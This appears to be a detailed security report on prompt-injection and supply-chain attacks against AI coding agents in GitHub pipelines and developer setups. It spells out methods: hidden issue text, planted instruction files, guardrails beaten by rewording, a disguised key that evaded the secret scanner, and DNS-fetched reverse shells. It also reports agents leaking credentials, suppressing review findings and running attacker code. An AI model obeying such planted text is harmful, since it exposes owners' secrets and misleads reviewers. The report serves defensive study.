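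Cline concluded that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has removed its AI triage jobs, and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens. The release job now proves its identity to npm, and each package carries a signed record of the source code it came from. An attacker can no longer steal an npm token and use it two weeks later, but someone who got code running inside the release job might still be able to publish, so Cline needed the cache change as well. The company now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page, and it is setting deadlines for answering security reports.

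### An earlier demonstration against Copilot

In August 2025, *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed how an issue could lead to altered software even when a maintainer had to approve the agent's work. It describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which writes a pull request after a maintainer assigns an issue to it. The attacker files a friendly request to add Spanish and French to a web application and includes instructions in text that GitHub does not display. After a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot, the agent follows these instructions and runs a script while installing a translation package. The script adds a backdoor, a concealed way for the attacker to run commands on the application's server. If the maintainer accepts the pull request, the backdoor goes live with the next version.

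Copilot removed HTML comments from issues, so the researchers hid their text in another kind of markup that Copilot did not remove. Copilot also ran behind a firewall that allowed connections only to listed network addresses. The list included the GitHub address that serves files from public repositories, so the researchers put their script there. They chose a lock file for the backdoor because programmers rarely read changes to these long, machine-written lists of the exact packages a project uses.

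The maintainer can stop this attack when assigning the issue or when reviewing the code. Trail of Bits built the application and acted as both attacker and maintainer, so the demonstration does not show how often a real reviewer would miss the backdoor. In the Cline attack, nobody had to assign the issue or approve the agent's actions.

### GitLost

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found a simpler attack that uses an issue. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub launched in February 2026 and which lets teams describe jobs for AI agents in plain language. In July, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* described how a public issue led such an agent to publish the contents of a private repository.

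Noma set up the test in its own GitHub organization, a shared account that can own many repositories. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent then read the issue's title and body. It could post comments and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers filed an issue in a public repository, written as a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. It asked, among other things, for the README files of other repositories. An automated rule assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the files and posted them in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the comment contained one README from a public repository and one from a private repository. A third targeted repository had no README.

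The agent used only the read and comment permissions the workflow gave it, but it used them for the attacker, who ran no commands and stole no credentials. Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", which is a slight exaggeration because filing an issue requires a GitHub account. The attacker also needs someone or something to assign the issue, although Levi reports that the attack worked with other triggers too.

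In May 2025, Willison had already written about a similar attack on GitHub's MCP server, the software that connects agents to GitHub. A user asked Claude to look at the issues in a public repository, and one issue led Claude to open a public pull request that revealed the names of the user's private repositories. A person had started that agent and might have been watching it, whereas the workflow in GitLost ran unattended.

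Noma presents GitLost as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a workflow with excessive permissions and a guardrail that failed. GitHub's documentation partly supports the second view. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a workflow cannot read other repositories unless a team supplies an access token that covers them. But GitHub also says that, by default, an author filter applies to everything the token can reach unless its settings name particular repositories. A team that supplies a broad token for one purpose therefore has to remember to narrow it for other uses.

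### GitHub's safeguards

GitHub had prepared for prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before Noma's report, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and that it will misuse permitted channels. The design has several layers:

- The agent runs in its own container, a closed-off environment on the machine, behind a firewall that limits which internet addresses it can reach.
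- Secrets stay outside that container. One separate component holds the key for the language model, and another holds the token for GitHub, so the agent can use both services without seeing either credential.
- The agent can't write to GitHub directly. It submits proposed changes, and after it finishes, ordinary software checks whether each is of a permitted kind, whether there are too many, and whether the text contains secrets or other unwanted content. Only then does the system carry them out.
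- The system logs network traffic, tool calls and requests to the model, so that a team can reconstruct what happened.

These layers address much of what went wrong at Cline. The agent would not have had access to the model key, and GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that arbitrary shell commands are off by default. None of the layers was well suited to stopping GitLost, because the attack did not involve stealing a credential or connecting to an outside server. The agent was allowed to post a single comment, and a check for secrets such as passwords and keys would not normally flag an ordinary README. The remaining obstacle was the model's own guardrail, which blocked the request at first, but Noma's researchers kept rewording the issue until the agent complied.

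GitHub also restricts who can start a workflow, by default to people with write access to the repository. But the person who starts a workflow may not have written the text the agent reads. In GitLost, an automated rule assigned the issue, which triggered the workflow, so a check on the trigger would not necessarily have examined the issue's author.

The author filter checks who wrote an issue, and under GitHub's current default for public repositories, it should keep an outsider's issue from reaching the agent. Levi does not mention the filter when describing the test workflow, so it is unclear whether Noma had lowered it or had filed the issue from an account the filter would trust. The filter works on what the agent retrieves through GitHub's tools, so a workflow that pastes an issue's title into the prompt, as Cline's did, would need a separate check.

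A rule based on secrecy would have stopped the leak no matter who wrote the issue. GitHub Next bases its filter on a formal model called decentralized information flow control, which can also track secrecy. Each item has a label, a set of tags that record which private sources it came from, and the agent has a label too. The agent may read an item only if the agent's label contains all of the item's tags, and may write to a place only if that place's label contains all of the agent's tags. To read the private README, Noma's agent would have needed the private repository's tag. A public issue doesn't have that tag, so the system would have blocked the agent from commenting there.

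GitHub Next says that the system attaches these labels but does not yet enforce the rule, so it cannot prevent leaks between repositories. In March, GitHub had promised to add controls "in the coming months" based on whether a repository is public or private. Strict enforcement would also prevent an agent cleared to read a private repository from answering on a public issue, even if its answer contained nothing private.

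### GitHub's response

Noma informed GitHub before publishing. Noma did not expect a code fix and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing access tokens between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register. Later that month, Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had issued no security advisory but had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable setup. The two reports conflict unless GitHub updated the documentation between them.

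Nobody has confirmed a real attack of this kind, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, still knew of none in September. GitLost shows that an agent with these permissions can leak private text, but not how many organizations have granted them or how often attackers have tried.

### Which permission would have broken each chain

Both attacks began when an outsider opened an issue and an agent responded to it automatically. They then relied on different permissions, so most restrictions that would have stopped one would not have stopped the other.

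| Restriction | Cline | GitLost | Automation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no shell | Stops the first step | No effect | Running code to reproduce a reported bug |
| Release jobs do not use the shared cache | Blocks the described route to the publishing tokens | No effect | None, but builds take longer |
| The agent can read only its own repository | No effect | Leaves nothing private to leak | Work that draws on several repositories |
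| A person approves each public comment | No effect | Stops the leak if the person notices it | Immediate replies |
| The agent never sees text from outsiders | Stops the first step | Stops the first step | Triage of most public bug reports |

Cline's triage agent would have lost little without the shell. Khan recommended letting it read files and use only the few GitHub commands its job required. Such an agent can still search the code, label an issue, spot a duplicate and suggest a cause. It can't run a user's example to see whether the program crashes, so a maintainer would have to do that or hand it to a separate job without access to anything valuable. A hostile issue title could still lead the agent to apply a wrong label or post a foolish comment.

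Keeping the cache out of the release jobs would have protected the publishing tokens from this route, and Khan estimates that it would add a few minutes to each build. It would not have restricted the agent, so an attacker could still have run commands in the triage job and taken the key for Claude. Khan also suggested publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that a stolen nightly token could not be used for an official release.

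The narrowest remedy for GitLost is a token that covers a single repository. That restriction has little effect on a workflow that only labels issues, but other teams have good reasons to grant more access. GitHub describes how the ten-person team behind Aspire, a set of tools for building distributed applications, uses an agentic workflow to draft documentation from merged product changes for experts to review. If the agent could access only one repository, it could not carry information between the product and its documentation, and writers would again have to work out what had changed from old pull requests. The agent starts from changes that the team has already accepted, so it has less need to read strangers' issues. A team could give an agent like this broad read access and give its public triage agent a separate, narrower token.

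Requiring a person to approve each comment is a weaker safeguard because it depends on the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who knows which files are private can fairly easily spot a private README in a draft reply, but a changed address in a lock file, as in the Copilot demonstration, is much harder to notice. Having to review every reply before a user receives it also removes much of the benefit of an automatic first response.

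## GitInject: attacks and restrictions tested in live build pipelines

The attacks on Cline and GitHub Agentic Workflows each involved one agent in one setup, and neither Khan nor Noma reported testing restrictions that might have stopped the attacks. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked agents from four vendors in working build pipelines, then repeated the attacks under seven sets of restrictions and checked how much useful work the agents could still do.

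### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Two earlier disclosures had shown that several vendors shared the weakness. In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described a pattern that the security company Aikido had found in many build pipelines, including those of at least five Fortune 500 companies. A workflow, the file that tells GitHub when to start a job and what the job may do, inserted the text of an issue or pull request into a model's prompt. The model could then use tools that had access to the job's secrets.

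Aikido tested this on a private copy of the Gemini CLI repository, using dummy credentials. The repository's agent sorted new issues and could run only four commands, which were for printing text and for displaying, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido filed an issue about a broken login button and added a passage made to look like part of GEMINI.md, the instruction file for Google's agent. The agent followed the passage and copied its Gemini key and GitHub token into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

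Exposure depended heavily on settings. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish an action, a package for running their agents in GitHub's pipelines. By default, both start only for users with write access to the repository. Daelman found that if a maintainer turned this check off for Claude, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged GitHub token. For Codex, the maintainer would also have to loosen a second setting, which normally removes the agent's administrator rights.

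In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, succeeded against agents from three vendors. A pull request title led Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review to run commands and publish the credentials it found as a security finding. An issue and its comments led Google's Gemini CLI Action to disclose a full API key. GitHub's Copilot agent followed instructions in an HTML comment after a maintainer had assigned the issue to it. Trail of Bits had described Copilot's filter for such text in August 2025, and SecurityWeek does not explain how the comment got past it. In all three cases the stolen data left through GitHub, so blocking connections to other sites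 would not have helped.

The vendors confirmed the findings and paid small rewards of $100 (Anthropic), $500 (GitHub) and $1,337 (Google). Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one command the attack had used. Google added warnings to its agent's built-in instructions, and GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objected that Anthropic and Google had not reduced their agents' broad access to tools. He expected the attack on Anthropic's agent to work again with a new payload, though he did not attempt a full bypass. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that none of the companies published an advisory, which left people on older versions unaware of the risk.

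Daelman and Guan each set out to find an attack that worked. Their reports contain little information about how often such attacks fail or which of an agent's safeguards matters most.

### Staging attacks in real repositories

For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository and adds a workflow, some source code and any secrets the job needs. It then opens the pull request or issue that carries the attack, and GitHub runs the job as it would for any other project. When the job ends, GitInject inspects the repository through GitHub's API, for instance to see whether a token has appeared in a comment, and then deletes it.

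The researchers preferred this kind of check to asking a model whether an attack had worked, because an injection could sway the judging model too. They made an exception for attacks on a reviewer's judgment, which succeed when the review omits a flaw. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each of these reviews against a list of criteria, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

The five workflows used Claude to review pull requests and to triage issues, Codex to review pull requests, Gemini as a general assistant, and Cline to answer comments on issues. The researchers used the vendors' published examples, with one change to the Gemini workflow. Such setups are common. In September 2026, a GitHub search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Claude's action, 2,200 that mentioned Codex's and 1,600 that mentioned Gemini's.

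The eleven attacks had four aims: to steal credentials, to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, to list the owner's private repositories, and to run up the owner's bill. Not every attack suited every workflow, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. Fifteen of these succeeded with at least one model, and every vendor's agent fell for at least one attack. The researchers ran each attack five times with each model they tried it on, and on GitHub the five runs always had the same outcome.

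The attack that runs up the repository owner's bill worked against all four vendors. An outsider fills a pull request's description up to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. Claude's action sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step, so the owner pays for the long description several times. One such pull request cost $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. The researchers did not run a sustained campaign, but they project that 100 such pull requests would cost the owner $32 to $111.

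### Why simulated tests misled

Researchers often test agents in simulators, where stand-in tools return prepared answers. To see how well these tests predict real outcomes, Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of pipeline attacks in the simulators AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They compared the simulated and live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In live pipelines, 14 of these succeeded and 55 failed.

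| Simulator | Live successes predicted (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. A developer who relied on either would have wrongly concluded that all 14 successful attacks were harmless.

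Many of the attacks missed in simulation involved data that a real job leaves behind. GitHub's standard checkout step, which copies the repository onto the machine that runs the job, also saves the job's GitHub token in a configuration file. The researchers found this copy after the live sandbox and network limits had blocked three simpler attempts to steal the token. The file does not exist in a simulator. A model can obey the attacker and look for the token there, but the simulated shell returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack.

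The false alarms occurred because the simulations lacked restrictions that the live pipelines had. A simulated agent could read a token from its environment or send data to an outside server, but in the live pipelines, the sandbox had removed that token and the network rules blocked the connection.

A live test can also mislead if it is run from the repository owner's account instead of an outsider's. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one targeted an agent that repairs failed builds. A pull request would add a failing test whose error message would lead the agent to move a release label onto unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the owner's account. From a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, the job never started because GitHub leaves out a piece of information about forks that the workflow required, so the researchers dropped the attack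 from their results.

The simulators' miss rates depend on the choice of attacks. Six of the ten underlying tasks needed something that exists only in a real pipeline, and two more depended on barriers that the simulators lack. The interval around AgentDojo's miss rate of 71% is also wide, from 45% to 88%. The simulators were not designed for build pipelines, and Isbarov and colleagues expect a simulator with the missing details to do better.

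### Instruction files from unmerged pull requests

Daelman's colleagues had only pretended that their text came from GEMINI.md. Isbarov and colleagues put theirs in the real file.

The harness presents an instruction file to the model as trusted guidance from the project. When an outsider opens a pull request, the checkout step runs before the agent starts and copies the code onto the machine as it would look after a merge. If the pull request adds or changes CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the harness therefore loads the outsider's version, although no maintainer has accepted it. Anthropic's action even included an instruction for Claude to "always read and follow" the file.

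Whether the researchers could steal a Gemini key depended on where they put the instruction to disclose it. Google's harness withholds the key from the commands the agent runs, but the key remains in the environment of the harness's own process. The researchers first asked for the key in the pull request's description, and none of the three Gemini models they tested disclosed it in any of five runs. When they put the same instruction in GEMINI.md, all three models disclosed the key every time.

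Another attack did not require a secret or a shell. The pull request added code to protect a web application against forged requests, but the code compared secret tokens in a way that could reveal them through small differences in timing. A new CLAUDE.md file contained an instruction not to report such comparisons and a claim that a separate security team reviewed them. Claude wrote that the comparisons were handled appropriately, and it raised only unrelated issues. When the researchers left out the file, Claude reported the flaw.

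This second attack is hard to recognize from its wording alone, because large projects do divide reviews between teams and a maintainer could have written the same paragraph in good faith. It was an attack because the person who wrote the code also wrote the rules for reviewing it.

### Which models resisted

The table counts the thefts and the attacks on judgment for each model. It leaves out the billing attack and the tests on Cline. The OpenAI models have fewer attacks in the middle column because the Codex workflow does not handle issues.

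| Model | Succeeded through a description or issue | Succeeded through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

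Seven of the nine models obeyed the instruction file in both attacks. For these seven, the researchers compared each attack with the same request placed in the pull request's description. In ten of the 14 comparisons, only the file worked. Both worked in the other four: the two attacks on GPT-4o mini, and the attack on the reviewer's judgment for each of the two Gemini Flash models.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the experiment, resisted every attack in the table, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the file's instructions both times. Isbarov and colleagues could not tell whether the resistance came from greater ability, different training or the harness's own instructions. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and Opus 4.7 was still vulnerable to the billing attack. Nakibly and Babo tested some of the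 newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released, but their tests did not include instruction files.

Five runs also leave a lot of room for chance. With a 95% confidence interval, the true success rate could be as low as 57% when all five runs succeed, and as high as 43% when none do. To test whether exact wording mattered, the researchers had a model rephrase two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways each, and ran each version once. All the versions placed in the instruction file worked, and none of those placed in the description did. The difference between the two routes is therefore probably real, at least for that model.

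The researchers also wrote pipelines that ran Claude on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The instruction file worked in all five runs of each attack on both sites. The description never worked on GitLab, but on Hugging Face it led Claude to disclose the token in all five runs and to overlook the flaw in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent trusts a description as much as an instruction file, but they did not look inside the agent to check. Because they wrote these pipelines themselves, the results don't show how GitLab's own agent, Duo, would respond.

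### What each restriction prevented and cost

Isbarov and colleagues measured the trade-off using five legitimate review tasks and nine attacks delivered through pull requests. In the legitimate tasks, the agent had to find a vulnerability, notice missing tests, avoid mistaking harmless text for a secret, confirm that a fix worked, and spot outdated documentation. All nine attacks succeeded without a defense, so the fractions show which kinds of attack a restriction stops, not how often attacks succeed in general.

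| Restriction | Tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeed (of 9) | What still works for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Do not save the GitHub token at checkout | 5 | 6 | Four attacks on judgment, theft of the Gemini key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the shell | 4 | 5 | Four attacks on judgment, the billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | Two attacks in the description, the billing attack |
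| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | None of the nine |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | Everything except automatic merging |
| Unsaved token, restricted tools and no Markdown | 4 | 2 | A misleading description, the billing attack |
| The same three measures and the author filter | 3 | 0 | None of the nine |

**Leaving the token out of the checkout** takes one line in the workflow file. It stopped three thefts because the token was no longer where the attacker had told the agent to look. It did not protect the Gemini key, which the harness stores elsewhere. The change did not impair any of the five tasks, but all five were reviews, and a job that sends changes back to the repository would need another way to log in. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the change to every project that uses GitHub's checkout step, whether or not it runs an agent.

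**Restricting the tools** stopped all four thefts, because each used a shell command to find the secret. The agent could no longer do the one task that required a shell. It could still write a misleading review, and the owner still paid for each request to the model.

Other tools can sometimes reach the same secrets. Microsoft found that Claude's action ran shell commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but ran its file-reading tool outside the sandbox. In Microsoft's lab, where anyone could start the agent, a planted instruction presented the theft as a compliance review. Claude read its own API key with the file tool and altered the key before printing it, so GitHub's secret scanner did not recognize it. Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and by May 5 Anthropic had blocked the tool from reading the files involved. Until then, a project that had removed only the shell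 would still have been exposed.

**Removing Markdown files** stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, because it deleted the file before the harness could load it. It also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to documentation, much of which is in Markdown. Removing Markdown and restricting the tools each made one task fail. Combining both with the unsaved token also made only one task fail, so the two restrictions apparently interfered with the same task.

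This measure also depends on a list of file types that the vendors keep extending. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from files in the TOML format, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test attacks through these files, but a Markdown filter would not remove them.

**The author filter** stopped all nine attacks because they came from people outside the trusted list. It would not stop a harmful instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. The filter also prevented one task from being completed in this test. In practice, as with GitHub's filter for Agentic Workflows, the loss depends on how much of a project's work comes from outsiders.

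**Limiting the agent to advice** prevented it from merging a pull request by itself, but all nine attacks still succeeded by the researchers' measure because the agent continued to leak secrets and write misleading reviews. A maintainer would have to notice the flaw after the agent had reported no problems.

For projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining an unsaved token, restricted tools and no Markdown. This combination allowed four of the five tasks and stopped seven of the nine attacks. Adding the author filter stops the other two attacks but also blocks one more task, which makes it a poor choice for some projects. In the earlier tests, the misleading description worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so choosing a stronger model may be enough to stop it. The billing attack costs the owner about a dollar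 each time. A project can limit that cost by rejecting very long pull requests before they reach the model, though this would also reject some legitimate ones.

The experiment did not score human approval of each run. GitHub can hold a job from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. While the job waits, none of these attacks can work, but the contributor gets no review either. Once a maintainer approves the job, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

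Microsoft recommends a rule of two, under which a workflow may meet at most two of Willison's three conditions for data theft. In this rule, the condition on communicating outward also covers the ability to change things. A review agent has to read strangers' code and post its findings, so it must work without access to secrets. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which keeps credentials outside the agent's container, would address the four thefts in GitInject. It would not stop the four attacks on judgment, because an agent without secrets can still misjudge the code.

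### Default settings and later fixes

GitInject's results apply to particular configurations, some of them more permissive than the defaults. Google's example workflow for Gemini uses the usual trigger for pull requests, under which GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs that start from a fork. Isbarov and colleagues replaced it with a trigger that makes the secrets available, which Google documents with a security warning. Without that change, an attacker could not have stolen the Gemini key from a fork. The researchers argue that projects wanting automatic reviews of outsiders' pull requests would naturally choose the riskier trigger.

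The Claude and Codex reviews kept the usual trigger. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains that its example review runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository, because GitHub withholds the secrets from other pull requests. This restriction and the default check for write access might have prevented a stranger from starting some of the attacks that GitInject counts as successful. *Security*, the guide for Claude's action, calls exceptions to the write-access check risky and reserves them for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labeling issues.

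Many projects depart from the safer defaults. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports widespread misconfigurations in working pipelines, in repositories with more than 200,000 stars combined. The vendors also made mistakes in their own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes 2026 Black Hat research in which a GitHub issue led Claude to run an attacker's code in Anthropic's own pipeline, exposing GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches before the researchers published. Other projects could have had the same weakness because the vendors had shipped similar default configurations to their customers.

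Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and released the attacks only after an agreed waiting period. They warn that any result may have changed since. Anthropic, for example, has changed how its action handles configuration files. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* describes a related flaw that let a pull request run arbitrary code in the pipeline by adding a file that connected Claude to an attacker's tools. Since version 1.0.74, the action has replaced this file and Claude's settings folder with the versions from the base branch, which contains code the project has already accepted.

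By late April 2026, the action also restored the CLAUDE.md in the repository's main folder. This should stop the attack that GitInject used against Claude. It is less disruptive than removing all Markdown, because the agent keeps the project's real instructions and can still review changes to documentation. The only drawback is that new instructions don't take effect until someone merges them. GitInject's defense experiment did not include this measure.

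The action did not restore CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads. In *fix*, the contributor mahangu (2026) proposed extending the protection to subfolders and keeping renamed copies of the outsider's versions for the agent to inspect. The proposal was still open in May. A lower-level version of Anthropic's action, for developers who build their own workflows, does not restore configuration files at all.

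OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* notes that workflows set to follow the latest release got the fix for the tool-connection flaw automatically, while those pinned to a particular version had to update. Developers often pin a version so that nobody can change the software in their pipeline without their knowledge, but pinning also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the version.

These changes protect pipelines. When a developer trusts a folder on their own computer, Anthropic considers that decision to cover configuration that later arrives from another branch, according to a reply quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*.

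## The 0DIN repository: compromise through ordinary setup instructions

A developer finds a repository, or receives a link to one, and asks an agent to get it running. In June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI, showed how this request alone could give an attacker control of the developer's computer (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*). The attack didn't need a pull request or a badly configured pipeline. Every file in the repository looked normal, and the agent did what the developer had asked.

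### From a setup error to a remote shell

The repository contained an invented deployment tool called Axiom. Its setup instructions were to install some Python packages and then run an initialization command once before using anything else. The developer copied the repository's link and asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code read the files, installed the packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with the error that Axiom was not initialized. The error message included the command to fix this, so Claude Code ran it.

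The command started a setup script, which fetched a configuration value from outside the repository and executed it. The value came from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. A domain's owner can also publish short texts there. The attacker owned the domain that the script looked up and had published a command that opened a reverse shell, meaning that the developer's machine connected to the attacker's server and ran the commands it received. The developer saw only two lines of output, one announcing the initialization and one reporting that the environment was ready.

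The attacker could now do anything the developer's account could do, including reading any Anthropic, Amazon cloud or GitHub keys stored in the developer's environment and installing a backdoor to keep access after the connection closed. The attacker could also change the payload by editing the DNS record, which would leave no trace in the repository's history. Hall and Engelbrecht note that a single link in a job posting or tutorial could reach many developers.

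Their account shows that the attack can work, but it does not give a success rate, the model's version or the approval settings, which determined whether the developer had to approve the initialization command. The researchers write that nobody had to approve a *suspicious* command, but somebody may have approved one that looked harmless. Neither their account nor The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* includes a response from Anthropic.

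### What scanners, reviewers and the agent could see

Hall and Engelbrecht argue that no scanner or human reviewer could have caught the attack, because the payload was never in the repository. A file scanner finds a DNS lookup, a network monitor records a routine name lookup, and the agent encounters a documented setup step.

This is true of the payload but overstated for the attack as a whole. The setup script had a line that executed whatever text an outside server returned. A careful reviewer, or a scanner with a rule against that pattern, could have flagged the line without knowing what the text would be. Such a rule would raise many false alarms, though, because many legitimate installers also download something and run it. Claude Code could have read the script too, but according to the researchers, it trusted the script and never saw the DNS record.

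Axiom's error message and setup notes named the same command, which probably helped the attacker. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of harness and model on a project whose error message recommended installing an unrelated package. All nine refused in all ten runs. The agents noticed, among other things, that neither the README nor the project's list of dependencies mentioned the package. Comparing Axiom's error message with its setup notes would have raised no suspicion.

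### Whether this is prompt injection

Hall and Engelbrecht call their attack indirect prompt injection. It fits Greshake and colleagues' broad definition, but the repository contained no instructions to ignore the developer, conceal anything or pursue a different goal. The developer had asked the agent for a working installation, which meant following the project's instructions.

The distinction affects which defenses can help. Goodside's trick worked because GPT-3 treated text it was supposed to translate as an instruction. A model that treated everything in a repository purely as information would still correctly conclude that setting up Axiom requires the initialization command. A filter for suspicious wording would have nothing to remove, as with NVIDIA's poisoned dependency. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have opened the same reverse shell. In this respect the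 attack resembles a Trojan horse, a harmful program that people run because it looks useful.

The agent still makes a difference because it removes the moment when a person reads a command before pressing Enter. Bagmar and Saraf consider this check an important safeguard, since the developer might notice an unfamiliar web address or a misspelled name. However, they did not compare agents with human developers, and they cite evidence that people also miss untrusted sources and vulnerable versions. An agent can also be more careful than a hurried person. In some of their runs, Claude Opus 4.8 unpacked a package without installing it, found code that collected secrets, and refused to continue.

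### Git settings that run before the model does

In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a group of flaws that did not involve the model. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight of them in seven coding agents. Git, the program that tracks a project's history, has a performance setting called core.fsmonitor, which can hold a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Git reads this setting from a configuration file in the project's hidden .git folder. Many coding agents query Git about the project in the background as they start, so an attacker who controls the configuration file can choose a command that runs with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

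In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In Qwen Code it ran before the developer had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke. In goose, the review command triggered it before the program contacted a model. Manifold located the problem in "the ordinary plumbing underneath". Training a model to resist injection can't help here, because the model hasn't yet read anything.

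However, the attacker must deliver the project in a way that includes the sender's configuration file. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, explains that copying a project with Git's ordinary clone command leaves this file out, because Git creates a new one. The file is included when the project arrives as a zip archive, on a USB stick or through a shared folder, as might happen when a client sends code for review or a job applicant submits a coding test. As of September 9, Heaton knew of no reports that anyone had exploited the flaws.

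The main route was already fixed in Goose, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code by the time of the disclosure. When Manifold tested again on September 1, its commands still ran in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, and through a second route in Claude Code. Anthropic had fixed a similar flaw in November 2025 by stopping Claude Code from running the Git check before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the same behavior in a version from June 2026.

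Trusting a folder exposes the developer to further attacks. Datadog Security Labs found two that worked after a developer had trusted a project but before the first prompt. In Codex, the project's settings started an attacker's program as though it were a connected tool. In Claude Code, the settings made the agent's automatic Git checks run a program from the repository. Cloning a repository copies these settings files but not its Git configuration. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a real attack that used such files. The Miasma worm planted one malicious program in the configuration files of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, so that the program ran when a developer opened a folder or installed dependencies.

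### How often agents fall for poisoned repositories

Several research groups have measured how agents handle projects with harmful content. In an early study, *"Your AI, My Shell"* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues used their testing framework, AIShellJack, to try 314 payloads on the code editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Up to 84% succeeded, depending on the configuration, though both products have changed a great deal since then. The payloads worked through text that the editors loaded as project guidance, and *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) points out that such text can be neutral in tone. An attacker can present a harmful action as a debugging step to complete before other work.

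Bagmar and Saraf studied attacks closer to 0DIN's, in which ordinary setup files lead the agent to install the wrong thing. They asked each agent to read a freshly cloned project, install its dependencies and check that it worked. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing. The table shows total results across all nine combinations of harness and model.

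| Problem in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible alternative spelling | 217 of 270 |
| Untrusted package server on an outside web address | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted package server hidden in the dependency list | 25 of 90 |
| Untrusted package server on the local machine | 17 of 90 |
| Package version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
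| Package recommended only by an error message | 90 of 90 |

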